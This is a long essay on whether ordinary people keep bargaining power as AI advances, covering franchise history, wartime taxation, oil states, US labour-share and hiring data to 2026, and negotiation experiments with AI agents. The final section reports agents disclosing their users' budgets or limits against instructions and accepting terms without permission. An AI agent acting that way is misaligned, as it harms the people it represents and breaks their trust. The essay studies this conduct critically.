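A ruling elite that extends the vote lets poorer people tax it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why an elite would do this as a commitment problem, and Aidt and Jensen set out a simplified version of their theory. In this theory, the poor threaten the elite only at certain times, such as after a lost war or during a slump. An elite that fears a revolt can promise higher welfare spending, but the poor know it can cut the spending once the danger has passed. The vote is harder to take back and gives poorer people a continuing say over taxes, so it can satisfy them when a promise of money would not.

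Suppose the rich get 100 a year while they rule alone, 70 in a democracy that taxes them and nothing after a revolution. They value income at 90% of the same income a year earlier, and they put the risk of revolution in an ordinary year at 2%. Democracy is then worth 700 to them, and keeping power is worth about 847 if they get through the present year. They will therefore keep power unless they put this year's risk of revolution above 17%. That threshold depends on how much democracy would take from them and how safe they expect to be in later years.

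| Income of the rich under democracy | Risk of revolution in an ordinary year | Risk this year above which they share the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% | 6% |
| 70 | 2% | 17% |
| 50 | 2% | 41% |
| 70 | 0% | 30% |

The last row is the most relevant to AI. An elite that expects surveillance and automated policing to keep it safe from next year on will hold out against a much greater danger this year. The second-to-last row suggests another difficulty. If a few owners received most income and could expect voters to take half of it, they would resist far more stubbornly than owners who stood to lose a fifth.

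Testing the theory is hard because riots and voting reforms in the same country may have a common cause. Aidt and Jensen therefore looked at revolutions in other countries. A revolution in Paris could warn a Danish minister that his own government might be in danger, but Danish politics had not caused it. They counted an event as revolutionary if rival armed groups with substantial popular support held important parts of the state for at least a month. In some tests, they gave more weight to events nearby or in countries with a related language.

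In 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938, one extra revolution abroad raised the share of the relevant population with the vote by just under two percentage points in the short run. The long-run effect was about 33 points, because extensions of the vote tended to last. This long-run estimate is fragile because it assumes that the effect of a revolution fades by about 6% a year. If the true rate were 5%, the estimate would be about 40 points. In a separate test of timing, one more revolution abroad roughly doubled the chance of a major reform in the same year, from about 4% to 8%. The effect was smaller but still clear in a wider group of 20 countries that included parts of eastern and southern Europe.

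Politicians at the time described their motives in similar terms. Earl Grey, who introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The Danish king accepted a constitution after news of the revolutions of 1848 reached Copenhagen. But elites who feared revolution sometimes resisted reform instead. When the same news set off mass rallies in Britain, 80,000 people volunteered as special constables to defend the existing order, and the next major extension of the vote did not come until 1867.

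Rivalry among elites may also have led to reform, with one faction extending the vote to gain supporters against another. Aidt and Jensen have no good measure of such rivalry. They argue that it cannot have produced the pattern they found, because quarrels between British parties did not cause revolutions in France. That is a sound defence of their result, but it does not show how many reforms rivalry caused by itself.

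Changing beliefs are an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. A revolution can spread arguments for equality as well as fear, and both spread most easily to places that are nearby or speak a related language. Aidt and Jensen allow for shifts in opinion that affected all of Europe at once, but their data can't distinguish fear from liberal ideas that spread from one country to its neighbour. *Workers of the world, unite!* called the threat of revolution a cause in the working paper, but the journal version (Aidt 2014) describes the evidence only as consistent with that threat.

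Rising incomes, schooling and the growth of towns explained little about when the vote spread. That counts somewhat against the view that elites extended the vote because a modern economy needed educated workers, though Aidt and Jensen warn that slow changes are difficult to link to sudden reforms. Their results suggest that the threat of revolt was the more immediate reason. That threat was serious partly because nineteenth-century governments needed soldiers to put down revolts, and soldiers from the same towns and villages as the rebels could refuse to fire. A government with automated forces would not face that risk, so the threat of revolt might not exist in the same form again.

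Extending the vote also had less effect than the theory implies. Aidt and Jensen point out that government in western Europe did not grow sharply right after the franchise widened. In Germany before 1918, a large share of men could vote, but the parliament they elected had little control over ministers.

### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

Taxes on the rich rose steeply with the world wars. In countries that raised mass armies, the top income tax rate was 4% in 1913 and later reached 63%, according to *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of a book by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage. Scheve and Stasavage had argued in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that the usual account of redistribution in political science and economics stressed the rise of democracy and ignored mass warfare. Their later article *Democracy, War, and Wealth* tested both explanations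 with inheritance tax records from 1816 to 2000. Good Authority, a political science blog, reports that the study covered 19 countries and found that mass warfare mattered more than universal suffrage.

This effect appeared only in wars where a large part of the population had to fight. Juliana Londoño Vélez similarly found that wars in which more than 2% of the population served led to substantial increases in top income tax rates in rich countries, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

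Scheve and Stasavage explain this by an argument about fairness, that a state that conscripts poor men should also take rich men's money. In slides for *Taxing the Rich* (2015), they quote David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, who was certain in 1914 that men who could not volunteer would not begrudge a fair share of their possessions while millions risked their lives.

Governments also needed the money. Some came out of the First World War with debts above 150% of a year's national output, and the rich had the most to tax. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) separates the two explanations by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same war debt, though some lost far more men than others. He used the home addresses of 839,626 dead soldiers to estimate the death rate among conscripts in each of the 509 constituencies of England and Wales.

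At elections between 1918 and 1935, left-wing parties gained 0.47 percentage points of the vote for every additional percentage point in that death rate. A death rate about three points higher would have given them 91 more seats over the period, out of roughly 3,500 contests at seven general elections. Tchaouchev also examined 424 votes on tax in the House of Commons. Members from places with heavier losses were more likely to support progressive taxes whatever their party, and the link was strongest among Conservatives, who traditionally opposed direct taxation. He accepts that debt probably mattered too. War deaths do not always help the left, and he cites research that connects German losses with votes for the extreme right.

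By the 1920s, the soldiers had gone home and could no longer threaten to stop fighting. If their leverage had come only from the army's need for them, it should have disappeared with the peace. But people still widely accepted that the soldiers had earned something, and the soldiers had the votes to enforce that claim. Military service and the vote may well have worked together, since conscripts without a vote had no easy way to claim what they were owed, and the vote by itself had done little to raise taxes on the rich.

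In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare increased the tax burden on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. This suggests that if AI concentrates wealth, a government might badly need people's service and still fail to make its richest citizens pay for it.

Armies became less dependent on large numbers of men decades before full automation. According to a summary of their book by the campaign group Canadians for Tax Fairness, Scheve and Stasavage argue that technology now allows wars with limited mobilisation, and that the case for taxing the rich as compensation has lost its force. *Taxing the Rich*, EuropeNow's review of the book, says supporters of progressive taxes found themselves on the defensive as memories of the wars faded. So ordinary people seem to have lost one source of bargaining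 power when states stopped needing mass armies. They kept the vote, as many countries ended conscription and remained democracies, but those countries still needed their people as workers and taxpayers.

### How well oil predicts the effects of AI

AI could in some ways strengthen governments more than oil has, because even the richest oil states need people to staff their security forces and run their wells. Iran's monarchy spent much of its oil income on the armed forces before 1979, yet it fell to a revolution. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, whom Smith and Waldner quote, blamed the shah's failure to rule through or in alliance with any independent social class. Strikes by oil workers in late 1978 also cut off most of the exports that paid for the regime, which shows how much leverage a few thousand people can have if they control the state's main source of income. AI that could run the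 wells and the security forces would end the state's dependence on people for both. Ross found that oil wealth went with higher military spending but not with larger armies, so even the historical link between oil and repression came partly from spending more money rather than employing more soldiers.

In other ways, the comparison with oil may overstate the danger of AI. Once developed, an oil field can produce for decades, and nobody can move it abroad. AI hardware becomes obsolete within years, so its operators must keep securing chips, electricity and investment, and the suppliers of any of these could make demands. A ruler who depended on those suppliers would have strong reasons to protect contracts and property, but much less reason to protect the rights of people who supplied nothing.

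Oil also earns large profits because good fields are scarce and exporters have often limited supply. If competition kept AI companies' profits low, a government could collect less from them than an oil state collects from its wells, and would still have to tax people's spending and other income. If one company or the state controlled the best systems, AI would resemble oil much more closely.

Researchers would also need different figures to spot an AI rentier state. Ross's measure of taxation combines taxes on company profits with taxes on people's wages and purchases. In his data, a government that relied on taxes on the profits of three AI companies would look like one that depended on millions of taxpayers. The share of revenue from taxes on ordinary people's earnings and spending would be a better measure.

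The most reassuring difference is that many of the countries likely to adopt AI widely were democracies long before it arrived, whereas most of the oil autocracies were not democracies before oil. If oil mainly keeps existing rulers in power, as the later studies suggest, the same mechanism would strengthen autocrats who adopted AI, but we could infer little from it about Norway, Britain or the United States. However, in all the democracies that gained oil wealth, voters still worked, paid tax and could bring the economy to a halt, and nobody has yet observed a democracy in which most voters could do none of these things.

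## Wages, hiring and ownership: figures to 2026 and expert forecasts

If governments and companies came to need people less, pay and hiring would probably change before voting rights or court rulings did. In the United States, the share of output that goes to workers has fallen to its lowest level on record, and employers have cut back on hiring for office jobs. But most of the fall in workers' share came before firms used much AI, and economists disagree about what caused it.

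### The labour share in 2026

The best-known US measure of workers' share of output covers all businesses except farms. That share was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Hourly pay still rose 0.7% more than prices in the year to that quarter, but output per hour rose 2.4%.

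The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour's share of income by dividing total pay, including benefits, by the value of output. It leaves out farming, government, non-profit organisations and owner-occupied housing, so the figure covers about 76% of the economy. Self-employed people's income is partly pay and partly a return on their business, so the bureau assumes that their hourly pay is the same as that of employees in the same sector. If AI allowed a self-employed designer to earn twice as much, the bureau would count the extra as income from capital.

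Output also includes the cost of replacing old equipment, which is not income for anyone. Computers and software go out of date quickly, so heavy spending on them can lower the labour share without making owners richer by the same amount. But owners have gained. Profit per unit of output at US companies outside finance rose 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

The bureau revises its figures as better data on pay and output arrive. Its first figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1%, which Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported as a record low. The bureau later lowered it to 53.7%. For the second quarter, it published 52.9% in August and 52.8% in September. Quarterly changes are often no bigger than these revisions, so a record set by a tenth of a point means little. But the revisions are much too small to explain a fall of 11 points over 26 years.

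Other US measures give different levels because they count different things.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay as a share of nonfarm business output, with an estimate for the self-employed (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 63.9% in early 2000 | 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income (Commerce Department) | At least half in every year since 1929 | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 |
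| Labour's share of private nonfarm business income, leaving out taxes on production and imports (Haver Analytics) | 69% in 2000 | 61% in 2022 |

The Commerce Department figure comes from Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The last row comes from Haver Analytics, an economic data company.

Labour's share of income has fallen much less worldwide than in the United States. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2024 that it had fallen by 1.6 percentage points in twenty years, with almost 40% of the decline occurring in the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022. Its method differs from the American one, so the levels are not comparable. But the difference in trends suggests that part of the American fall is due to something specific to the United States, and not just to technology that every country can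 buy.

### How much of the fall is due to AI?

A rough calculation suggests that AI caused at most a small part of the eleven-point fall in the labour share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows the share falling by 1.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and by a further 1.6% in the following year. Working back from 52.7% gives a share of about 54.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Nearly ten of the eleven points had therefore gone by then, when only a third of US workers used generative AI for their jobs at all. Even if AI caused all of the fall since then, it would account for about an eighth of the total.

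AI could still have had a larger effect on the labour share than this suggests if it prevented a recovery that would otherwise have happened. The labour share used to recover in the later years of an economic expansion, according to the New York Fed, part of the US central bank. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply than in earlier expansions and did not meaningfully recover. After the pandemic, it behaved more as it had before 2000, rising sharply, then declining modestly, then staying flat. If it was following the pre-2000 pattern, a recovery might still have been to come.

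The New York Fed economists also checked whether activity had shifted towards industries that pay less of their income to workers. Such shifts contributed about as much as in earlier periods. Richard Audoly, one of the economists, told S&P Global (2026) that workers' share of income seemed to be falling across all industries. That counts against AI as the main cause, since construction firms use much less AI than software companies.

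Several analysts date the change to before the AI boom. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, who found that the return on capital was higher after the pandemic than before it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely came before AI, and that the labour share could fall below 50%. Haver Analytics notes that many people expect AI investment to reduce labour's share further, but that "it hasn't happened yet".

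Haver Analytics suggests that the drop between 2000 and 2022 came from software that predated today's AI but could already do some of people's work unaided. If so, AI would be adding to a process that has been weakening workers for 25 years.

The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that AI can hold down wages without replacing any workers. Data centres are expensive to build but employ few people to run them. If money that would have gone into housing or factories goes into data centres instead, employers need fewer workers. Krugman expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. He acknowledges that labour's share of income was already falling rapidly before the AI boom.

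Some evidence fits Krugman's account. Hiring Lab reports that growth in total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently firms use workers and equipment together, slowed from 1.5% to 0.8% in 2025. Output per hour rose largely because firms had bought more equipment and software, including AI. However, hours worked in manufacturing rose 0.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so any shortage of investment there had not yet reduced factory work. The effect Krugman describes should also fade if AI investment slows, unlike the loss that Drago and Laine fear.

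### Technology or policy?

In a 2024 paper for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that deliberate policy choices favouring employers, more than technology, explain weak wage growth. They point to the decline of unions and a federal minimum wage that has lost value. They think AI threatens workers because employers already have more bargaining power, and that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' position.

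The decline of unions also fits poorly with the timing, because much of it came before the labour share began its long fall. Union membership among private-sector employees fell from about 17% in 1983 to 9% in 2000, but the labour share stayed between 60% and 65% from the end of the Second World War until 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

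But Bivens and Zipperer focus mainly on typical workers, and the labour share includes the pay of surgeons and chief executives. The economist Jared Bernstein points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the share could rise because the highest earners were doing better, even as low earners fell behind. Typical workers could therefore have lost bargaining power in the 1980s and 1990s without the labour share moving much. Policy explains how pay is divided among workers better than it explains why owners' share rose after 2001.

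Policy has also changed recently in ways unrelated to AI. The National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections and rules on unfair treatment of workers, could not issue decisions for nearly a year in 2025 because President Trump had removed a member and left it without a quorum. Popular Information reports that the board oversaw 1,498 union elections in 2025, 30% fewer than the year before. The government has proposed a rule that would make it easier to treat workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. Attributing the whole decline in workers' bargaining power in these years to AI would therefore overstate AI's effect.

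The two explanations also work together. If a call centre could use AI to do half its work, staff with a strong union might win shorter hours or a share of the savings, while staff without one might face redundancies. This is a good argument for unions while employers still need workers, but a much weaker one under full automation.

### The missing white-collar jobs

A company that uses AI in place of people may be able to avoid layoffs by leaving posts empty when workers quit. Layoff figures will not include these lost jobs. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, looked for this effect in a November 2026 study, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if earlier growth had continued.

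*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if employment had continued on its 2005–2019 path, compared with the actual 31.9 million. The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it was almost unchanged across the wider economy.

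The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend the researchers chose. Office-based sectors added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). If they had continued at that pace until September 2026, they would have gained 2 million jobs instead of losing 700,000, a gap of 2.7 million. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated the gap at about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. These estimates compare actual employment with a projected trend, and nobody knows what would have happened without AI.

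According to the study, high interest rates and the end of a hiring spree during the pandemic may account for some of the gap. White-collar employment also peaked only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, before many firms could have reorganised around it. Levanon doubts that the pandemic is the main reason, because the gap has kept growing. Some firms may also have cut costs early because they expected AI to make up for the cuts, according to Axios. If so, people lost job opportunities because of AI that was not yet doing their work.

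RAISE US also has partners with an interest in the subject, including Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). It isn't obvious which result they would prefer, since a large effect on jobs makes AI look both powerful and dangerous.

In July, Barr (2026) told a conference in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that there was little sign AI had displaced workers across the whole economy, but some evidence that it had made it harder for young people to get started in certain jobs. That seems to fit the later figures too. Slower hiring of beginners matters for bargaining power in the long run because people who never get a first job don't gain the experience that would make them hard to replace.

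Slow hiring also weakens people who keep their jobs, because they have fewer other offers to turn to. For this reason Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose work. Irwin and Brown report that he proposes using revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. These jobs would preserve some of people's leverage while governments wanted to fill them, but less if they existed only to keep people busy, because a government would lose little if people refused to do them.

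### Measuring bargaining power more directly

The labour share and the number of jobs can both change without any change in bargaining power. Leduc and Liu try to isolate bargaining power by fitting their model to US data on unemployment, vacancies, pay and productivity, then estimating how much of the pattern came from the threat of automation. In the model, the threat is greatest in a boom, when firms struggle to hire and pay would otherwise rise quickly. This helps explain why pay varies much less than unemployment and vacancies do. But the threat is not visible in the data, so anything else that held pay back in a boom, such as long contracts, could look like the effect of automation.

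*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of conversations with Anthropic's AI system Claude to see which jobs used AI most. It tested whether pay in heavily exposed jobs changed more after 2023 than pay in other jobs. Real wage growth in the exposed jobs declined by 6.7%, with no detectable effect on employment, a pattern that would fit a loss of bargaining power. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

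If this is right, workers' pay can fall without job losses, and employment figures won't show the decline. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change. Among service workers it was 24.3%, which is large enough to cast some doubt on the method. Low-paid workers had won unusually fast raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and the end of that shortage could have slowed their pay growth at the same time as AI spread.

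The total loss is also small so far. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. That is a serious loss for a family, but the total is only about 0.1% of nonfarm business output. They call their estimate conservative, but the true figure would have to be many times larger to explain much of the fall in the labour share.

### Who owns the capital

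Most people own little capital, which makes a falling labour share matter more. According to figures Barr gave in July, the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of wealth and the richest 0.1% hold 15%. An average household in the top 0.1% therefore has at least 2,500 times as much wealth as an average household in the bottom half. Ownership of company shares is even more unequal, according to the figures Trammell and Patel use.

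Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs shares this concern and thinks most Americans own too little capital to benefit. Krugman goes further, arguing that a falling labour share speeds up a slide into oligarchy because the gains go mainly to a small class of extremely rich people who also dominate politics.

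Publicly traded companies own only part of the AI industry. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of it, OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Later fundraising changes such stakes. Millions of people own a little of OpenAI through Microsoft shares in their pension funds, but fund managers usually vote those shares, so a saver with $10,000 in a broad fund has no real influence over either company.

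It is still uncertain how concentrated the AI industry will become. Barr described two possible futures without predicting either. In one, competition makes AI a cheap commodity that small businesses can use as easily as large ones. In the other, the leading companies extend their lead because they have the most data and computing power and can use their own AI to build better AI. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science paper, argues that the enormous cost of computing has already concentrated capital further and given technology companies more reason to try to control their regulators.

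### What experts expect

Forecasts of the effects on jobs vary widely, partly because forecasters ask different questions. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that about 11 million US workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to move to new occupations over the next decade. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, still expect that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. But more than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid 40% of work, and only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential. Workers who have to move might spend a long time with old skills that give them little leverage before they acquire new ones.

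*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three scenarios that Anthropic has published for the US job market. In one of them, a fifth of white-collar jobs would disappear within four years. Applied to the jobs in the Burning Glass study, that would be a loss of about 6.4 million jobs, or 1.6 million a year. This is eight times the actual decline since April 2023, which has been about 200,000 a year. Anthropic did not present this scenario as its forecast.

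*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that models differ widely on which occupations are most vulnerable. The authors think this may be why the public is undecided. Many people fear that AI will take their jobs, yet a majority seem optimistic about its overall effect, and the answers change with the wording of the question. Krugman wrote in 2026 that over the previous few months he had become more sceptical of some extreme scenarios but more worried about the value of many traditional skills.

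Researchers have mostly surveyed experts about when AI will reach certain abilities. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that it will happen this century, and the medians would be later if they included the chance that it won't. The respondents answered in April and May, and AI has advanced quickly since then.

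That milestone would remove the need for most office workers but not for nurses, builders or soldiers. An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, covered something closer to full automation. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, assuming science continued without serious disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. They asked others about every *task* instead of every occupation, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.

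The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. The date for occupations was also 48 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. The researchers evidently had no settled view, and their answers are now three years old. It would be unwise to plan around any of these dates, or to conclude from the later ones that there is plenty of time.

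None of these surveys included a question about whether ordinary people will lose bargaining power or could win it back. The forecast dates are a poor guide to respondents' views on this. Someone who expects full automation by 2047 might also expect voters to keep control of taxes and the police, while someone who expects it in 2116 might think the threat of automation will weaken most workers within ten years.

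## Experiments in which AI agents bargain for people

AI could also help ordinary people bargain better. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces estate agents and lenders who do deals every week, and a patient disputing a hospital bill faces an office that has handled thousands of disputes. If everyone had an AI agent that negotiated well and cost almost nothing to run, it could make up for much of their inexperience. Agents might also help scattered people act together, which could help them more than negotiating skill.

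### Cheap negotiators and quick coalitions

Many deals never happen because arranging them would take more effort and money than they are worth. Economists call these burdens transaction costs, and they include learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, predicts that AI agents will do much of this work at very low cost. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if transaction costs were low enough. An agent could draw on experience from millions of transactions, so a first-time buyer would bargain like a daily one. It could also negotiate with many landlords at once, and start in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027.

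Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) in a personal capacity. In the essay, he imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. The residents' AI agents form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting the pollution, which makes them "a powerful digital union". He also imagines a developer who wants to build in a neighbourhood. To stop one homeowner from holding out for a very high price, each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

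How much the residents could get depends on who holds the rights. Suppose the extra emissions are worth $5 million to the factory and do $300 of harm to each resident, or $3 million in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory must buy their consent, and they can get between $300 and $500 each. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it at least $5 million to prevent $3 million of harm, so they would get nothing and breathe the fumes, however good their agents were. Krier accepts this and calls the starting allocation of rights a constitutional choice, to be left to existing law and democratic politics. He also accepts that a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs the cash.

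Agents could still make a big difference to people whose existing rights are too expensive to enforce. Few people will hire a lawyer to recover $300, but 10,000 people owed that much might let an agent do it. Deals with governments are harder to enforce, because no outside body can make a government keep its word. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make breaking a promise more politically damaging. This requires voters to be able to punish the government, so his solution relies on the vote as well as on the agents.

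### Project Deal

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the AI company's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In December 2025, the company's AI system Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices and in what style. Each employee got a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

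Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not know which until they had answered a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants later met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

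People represented by Opus, the stronger model, did better. In the mixed markets, they completed about two more deals each, when the average participant took part in between five and six per market. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was around an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20 (the median was $12). In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. Anthropic cautions that the price gaps may be overestimated if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

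The two price effects almost cancel out. The estimates imply that the price would be only 23 cents lower if buyer and seller both had Haiku than if both had Opus. People got a better price by having a better agent than the other side, so prices would stay roughly the same if everyone upgraded.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. A loss of $2.50 is also hard to spot on a second-hand object with no standard price. People might notice more easily if an agent overpaid for something with a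 known price, such as a train ticket.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether items sold or on the prices people paid. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the advantage was not significant after Anthropic adjusted for that. Anthropic notes that an earlier study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that instructions did affect results. If the model usually matters more than the instructions, a shrewd user with a cheap agent cannot easily compensate by giving it better instructions.

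Agents might become so cheap that everyone has a good one. Krier compares them to phones, which work no better for a billionaire than for anyone else. Shahidi and colleagues agree that copying software costs almost nothing, but add that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing it uses. In that case, a company could spend $1,000 on computing to save $50,000 in a dispute, while the customer relies on a free agent.

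### When both sides have better agents

An earlier experiment also found that weaker agents got worse deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over simulated electronics, vehicles and property. A weak model paid about 2% more than a strong one when buying from a strong seller, and earned 9.5% less on average when selling to a strong buyer. The models are now old, and the averages come from only 39 negotiations, in which expensive property probably accounted for most of the money.

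Buyers' agents with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts. In some cases, an agent revealed its budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the buyer ended up paying more than the list price. An agent may therefore bargain less well if it can see its user's bank balance.

Newer models still differ in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online shop for a year and measured how much of the bargaining range each kept when dealing with suppliers. Accepting the first quote would have scored 0.50. The best model scored 0.81 and the worst 0.60.

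For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. In one set, they paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in every combination. The table gives the buyer's share of the gains.

| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Buyers and sellers each do better with GPT-5.2, whichever model the other side uses. But if both upgrade to it, the buyer's share falls from 41.9% to 37.9%. If only the seller upgrades, the buyer's share falls to 35.2%, so the buyer would have to pay for the better model just to limit the loss. The four-point drop when both upgrade is small and may not hold for other models. When models from different companies bargained, capability did not determine which model did better. Alibaba's most capable model kept only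 27% of the gains when it sold to its American rivals.

Patience affected the split more than capability did. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. When both agents used OpenAI's models, the buyer got about 67% if the seller was impatient and 26% if the buyer was. The design of the main experiment explained only 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion.

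Outside the laboratory, patience mostly comes from money and alternatives. A tenant whose lease ends on Friday could tell an agent to act as though there were no hurry. The other agent in the experiment believed such claims, but a landlord who knows when the lease ends will hold out until the tenant is nearly out of time. A company with hundreds of flats can afford to leave one empty for a month, so its agent can truthfully say that it is in no hurry.

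Better models at least avoid the worst errors. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the oldest and weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the most capable never did. As good models get cheaper, fewer people will lose money on contracts their agents accept.

### Facing a company

Project Deal was a market among colleagues with similar budgets and experience. Sellers could refuse any offer they disliked and keep their item, and none of them needed a sale to pay rent. No participant ran the marketplace or could change its rules, and buyers and sellers would see each other again at work. Anthropic acknowledges that agents would face very different incentives in "a world of corporations".

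In *PieArena* (2026), students who had taken a semester-long negotiation course bargained against GPT-5 in a simulated hiring negotiation, with each side playing both recruiter and candidate. Across the 40 negotiations analysed, the students took 53.8% of the gains and the AI 46.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A job applicant with no training could probably benefit from such an agent, but the recruiter could use one too.

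Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 openly available models in 1,435 scenarios, most of which involved an institution such as an insurer, a hospital billing office or a landlord. The institution's side followed a fixed script. A simple program with sensible rules handled 92% of the scenarios correctly and won 70% of the possible gains for its user. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit, such as the lowest refund the user would accept, the gains fell to zero, because the institution offered exactly that amount and would not improve on it.

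The AI models revealed their user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In 48% of the agreements they reached, they broke at least one duty to the user, for example by accepting terms without permission or disclosing private facts. Counting closed deals would have missed these breaches, since an agent can break a duty to its user in every deal it closes. Liu's institution bargains harder than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they know it. Liu also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the best commercial agents might do considerably better.

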